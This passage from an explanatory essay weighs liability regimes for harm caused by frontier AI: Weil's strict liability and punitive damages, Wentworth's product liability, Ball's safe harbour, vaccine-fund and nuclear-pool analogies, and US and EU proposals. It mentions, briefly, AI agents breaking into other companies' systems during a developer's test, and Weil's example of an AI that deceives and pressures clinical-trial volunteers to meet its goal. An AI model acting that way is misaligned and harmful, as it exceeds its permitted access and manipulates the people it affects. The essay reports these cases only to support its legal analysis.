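Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was somewhat more optimistic when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. He thought victims could use state negligence and product liability law, as well as laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. But he expected years of confusing decisions and wanted Congress to consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

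In the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, so the case does not test the question of damages. OpenAI called the incident serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

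### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil set out the best-known argument for stricter rules in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It has five premises.

1. **AI developers expose outsiders to risks that the developers do not pay for.** This is plainly true of the research model in the example, whose victims bear $9 billion of expected harm a year. It is less clear that developers enjoy all the benefits. If a model leads to a new medicine, most of the gain goes to patients, so charging the developer for every harm while it collects only part of the benefit could discourage useful work.

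2. **Reasonable care can't remove the risk.** Nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably do what its developer intends. A developer could follow every accepted practice, owe nothing under negligence law, and still cause a disaster. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the same doubt about negligence (Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*). A plaintiff also has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and for some failures there may be none.

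3. **Courts should therefore treat the development of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.** American courts already impose strict liability for activities such as blasting, which remain very dangerous even when people do them carefully. But these activities must also be uncommon. Only a few companies train frontier models, so training fits the category well. Asking a chatbot for advice does not.

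4. **Strict liability fails when a loss is too large for anyone to pay or insure.** The research model illustrates this. Even if the company pays all it has, it pays for a tenth of the harm.

5. **Smaller accidents can be used to charge for the catastrophe that might have happened.** A model that could cause a disaster will probably cause some lesser harm first. Weil would let courts add punitive damages in those cases, even if the developer was neither malicious nor reckless.

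In an example of Weil's, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part, and the drug makes them ill. Ordinary damages would cover their medical costs. But the incident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same fault might have done far worse.

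To work out the extra damages, let *P* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *W* what the company could pay, and *m* the expected number of smaller accidents a year from the same fault. The extra award for each small accident should be

*P(L − W) / m*

For the research model, *P(L − W)* is 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion a year. If the model causes three small accidents in an average year, each should cost the company an extra $3 billion. The company's total expected bill then rises from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which equals the expected harm. Halving the chance of a catastrophe now saves the company $5 billion, so it makes sense to spend $3 billion on the precaution that does this.

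### Whether punitive damages could do this work

Weil's plan depends on an early warning, because if a fault first appears in a catastrophe, no earlier trial will have made the company pay for it. The 2026 break-ins support Weil on this point, since they revealed dangerous behaviour while doing fairly little harm, but they don't show that every dangerous fault will be revealed before it causes a catastrophe.

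Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is even harder. A jury that believed the chance was 0.1% instead of 1% would award a tenth as much, and expert witnesses could defend either number. Executives would have to guess years in advance what a jury would believe. Even the Florida verdict against Tesla, which concerned a crash that had actually happened, was hard to predict.

The Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be lawful. If a small accident did $10 million of harm, an extra $3 billion would be 300 times as much. Congress could create a separate penalty payable to the government, but that would look more like a regulatory fine than damages in a lawsuit.

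The company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it trains the model to stop deceiving trial volunteers but doesn't fix the underlying fault. If small accidents then fall from three a year to one, the extra award for each should rise from $3 billion to $9 billion, but a court would have to know that the fault was still there to set the higher award.

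Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would have to estimate the risk before selling cover, so developers would pay for that risk before any accident happened. This addresses the worry about warnings better than punitive damages do. But if no insurer were willing to sell the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban.

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for three legal changes that would make AI companies answerable both for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. His case is strongest for new harms such as break-ins, where strict liability doesn't discourage a safer substitute for human work. Applying strict liability to every mistake a frontier model makes could discourage such a substitute. Courts could avoid this by limiting strict liability to the dangers that make the activity abnormally dangerous,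 and judging a model's wrong dose recommendation by the ordinary rules for medical advice.

### Who should pay when a user does the harm

In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, Wentworth (2023) argues that manufacturers should pay for harm even when customers misuse their products. In Wentworth's example, pilots kept retracting the landing gear while landing because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Blaming the pilots changed nothing, but putting a small rubber wheel on one of the levers solved the problem. When millions of people use a product, some will misuse it, and only the manufacturer can do much about how often that happens.

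Wentworth argues that this would not drive useful products off the market, because a company can pay the damages and raise its prices. That holds only if customers have no cheaper and more dangerous alternative. Patients have such an alternative when an AI competes with doctors who pay for 2% of the injuries they negligently cause.

Wentworth strongly opposes punitive damages because they can force a company to abandon a product that is worth its risks. He allows one possible exception, for harm that is common but seldom leads to a claim. Weil's proposal has a similar justification, since victims of a catastrophe could collect so little. The two disagree less than they seem to, but Weil's proposal requires estimates about a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, whereas Wentworth's exception requires only an estimate of how many victims sue.

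Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that malice differs from carelessness. A better lever permanently prevents a careless pilot's mistake, but a criminal will look for a way around each new safeguard. Deliberate harm can also be enormous. One reader asked whether the rule would have bankrupted Boeing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the $9 million per death that Walker Smith uses, about 3,000 deaths would have cost about $27 billion. Congress limited the liability of the airlines, and later of aircraft makers, and created a fund that paid victims and their families about $7 billion. An AI company might expect similar help, which would weaken its incentive to prepare for catastrophes.

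### Ball's private standards

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a safe harbour for AI developers. The government would authorise several private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers meet them. Joining the scheme would be voluntary. If a developer joined and met the standards, nobody could sue it in tort for harm its customers caused by misusing its models.

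Ball prefers private bodies to a single regulator because AI changes quickly and no one knows which methods of oversight work best. Different bodies could try different methods, and the government could withdraw authorisation from those that did poor work. The bodies would examine each company as a whole, including its internal research, instead of one model at a time. They could also help competitors share safety information, which companies may avoid doing directly for fear of breaking competition law.

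Ball, a leading advocate of protecting AI developers, limits the proposal to software and tentatively concludes that existing law is good enough for self-driving cars and robots.

Developers may choose the most lenient body. Credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers choose and pay, gave high ratings to many of the mortgage securities that failed in 2008. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and a shorter outline of his plan would deny protection to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The plan would still depend on the government being able to tell a good private body from a bad one.

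The safe harbour would also harm victims of misuse. Someone who loses her savings to a fraudster can seldom collect from him, and under the safe harbour she could not collect from the developer either. She never agreed to give up that claim and would get nothing in return, unlike a worker under workers' compensation or a parent who can claim from the vaccine fund.

Whether developers would join Ball's safe harbour depends on how much liability they face outside it. If a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages for misuse and certification costs $80 million, it will stay out. If stricter law raised its expected damages to $200 million, it would join. The safe harbour therefore works best alongside the kind of liability Weil wants. The two proposals are also compatible because Ball's protection covers what customers do with a model, and would not cover agents that broke into another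 company during the developer's own test.

### Whether the vaccine bargain would transfer

AI companies might ask for a bargain like the one Congress gave vaccine makers, in which a compensation fund replaces most lawsuits. That bargain relied on three conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks.

The first is a binding safety regulator. An exemption from liability is fairly safe when an agency already forces companies to be as careful as liability would. Companies can release frontier models without approval from any American agency. In September 2026 the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". After Anthropic disclosed that its own models had caused an incident, a White House task force warned developers to report incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences.

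Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them, according to the researcher Risto Uuk in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The office has asked several companies about their safety practices. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, complains that enforcement is still too weak, and an exemption from liability would be risky until that changes.

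The vaccine programme lists 14 injuries, with a time limit for each. No one could write such a list for a general-purpose model, because it may cause harms as different as libel and helping with a robbery. A list might be possible for narrow uses. A fund for automated prescriptions could list known drug reactions, and a fund for computer break-ins by agents could pay to restore the computers, since the agents' logs would often show what they had done.

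The last requirement is a workable fund. Vaccine injuries that lead to payment are rare, steady and small enough for a tax of 75 cents to cover. If a billion people each paid $1 a month towards an AI fund, it would collect $12 billion a year, more than the $10 billion of expected harm from the research model. But if a catastrophe happened after five years, the fund would hold only $60 billion, and the government would have to provide the remaining $940 billion. A flat charge, like Pearl's sales tax, would also give developers no reason to be safer.

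Nuclear power offers a different model, in which operators share the cost of accidents. American operators must buy private insurance for each site and, after a serious accident at any plant, contribute to a common pool. The insurance and the pool together provide about $16 billion. Because each operator pays for the others' accidents, it has a reason to care how well they run their plants. The same arrangement could lead AI companies to watch one another, though $16 billion is less than 2% of the loss in the example.

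There is also less need for a bargain. Congress protected vaccine makers when some vaccines had only one or two suppliers left. Frontier AI companies have not been leaving the market, and the complaint at the Senate hearing was that they were moving too fast.

### Proposals in Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making developers liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. He and David Sacks, Trump's former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Their argument depends on existing law making developers pay, which Ohm and Weil doubt.

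Members of both parties have proposed to change the law instead. The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) would set separate rules for the developers of AI systems and the businesses that deploy them, and would let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could infer a defect without proof of the specific fault if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect. This inference resembles the one in Casey's barrel of flour example, and it would help plaintiffs who cannot explain why a model behaved as it did.

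The Hugging Face incident led Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, to propose a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the federal hacking law to impose civil and criminal liability. The Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the bill's main terms. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to install reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

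A "should have known" standard gives companies less reason to avoid looking for risks. A company that tests its agents' hacking skills knows that they have some, so a case like the Hugging Face one would depend on whether the company's safeguards were reasonable.

Murphy said executives could go to prison. Criminal penalties make economic sense when a company can't pay for the harm it might do, because the threat of prison still deters someone who has run out of money. The penalties could also make executives too cautious about useful products, so it matters that the bill is limited to hacking.

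*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers. The act would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. That bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and put government evaluators inside their companies.

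| Proposal | Who could be liable | What would make a developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and deployers | A defective design or an inadequate warning, among other grounds |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm to outsiders, even after reasonable care |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers | Unintended actions by a model against outsiders |

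Government evaluators are the part of these proposals most relevant to catastrophes, since they could notice a danger before anyone had a reason to sue. The two drafts that make it easiest to hold developers liable cover only harm to people who aren't users. A patient who takes a chatbot's bad advice is a user, so ordinary law would still govern most errors AI makes in work people used to do.

Colorado splits fault between an AI system's developer and the company that deploys it. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage, and a court assigns 30% of the fault to the developer and 70% to the small business that deployed it, which has only $100,000. If each owes only its own share, the victim collects $400,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole $1 million from the developer. Splitting fault encourages both companies to be careful, but the victim bears the loss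 when one of them can't pay.

### What the companies want

OpenAI says it supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify at the Senate hearing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a rule would apply to few companies, including OpenAI. OpenAI can consistently support it while fighting the California lawsuit, which concerns existing law.

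TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill to lawmakers that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company said the draft contained sensible policies. Hashim (2026) replies in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than an existing bipartisan proposal and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

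The $1 billion threshold itself is easier to defend. A large company could pay for that much damage, so lawsuits can still deter it from causing smaller losses, and a regulator is most useful for larger ones. This reasoning only holds if victims of the smaller losses can sue successfully. If courts reject their claims, a company could release a model that threatens $900 million of damage without being blocked or having to pay for the harm.

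### Europe's division

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have made negligence easier for victims to prove, without imposing strict liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm.

In October 2026 the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed in the European Parliament about whether to bring such rules back. The Socialists called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules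 in its AI Act and needs less regulation.

The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but a fine does not compensate anyone. The new Product Liability Directive provides compensation, but only to individuals, and only for injury, psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. If an AI agent broke into a European company's computers, the company could not use the directive and would have to rely on the law of its own country. Van Sparrentak's comparison with exploding chargers works for harm to individuals, such as a house fire, but the break-ins of 2026 mostly hit companies and governments, which the directive does not compensate.
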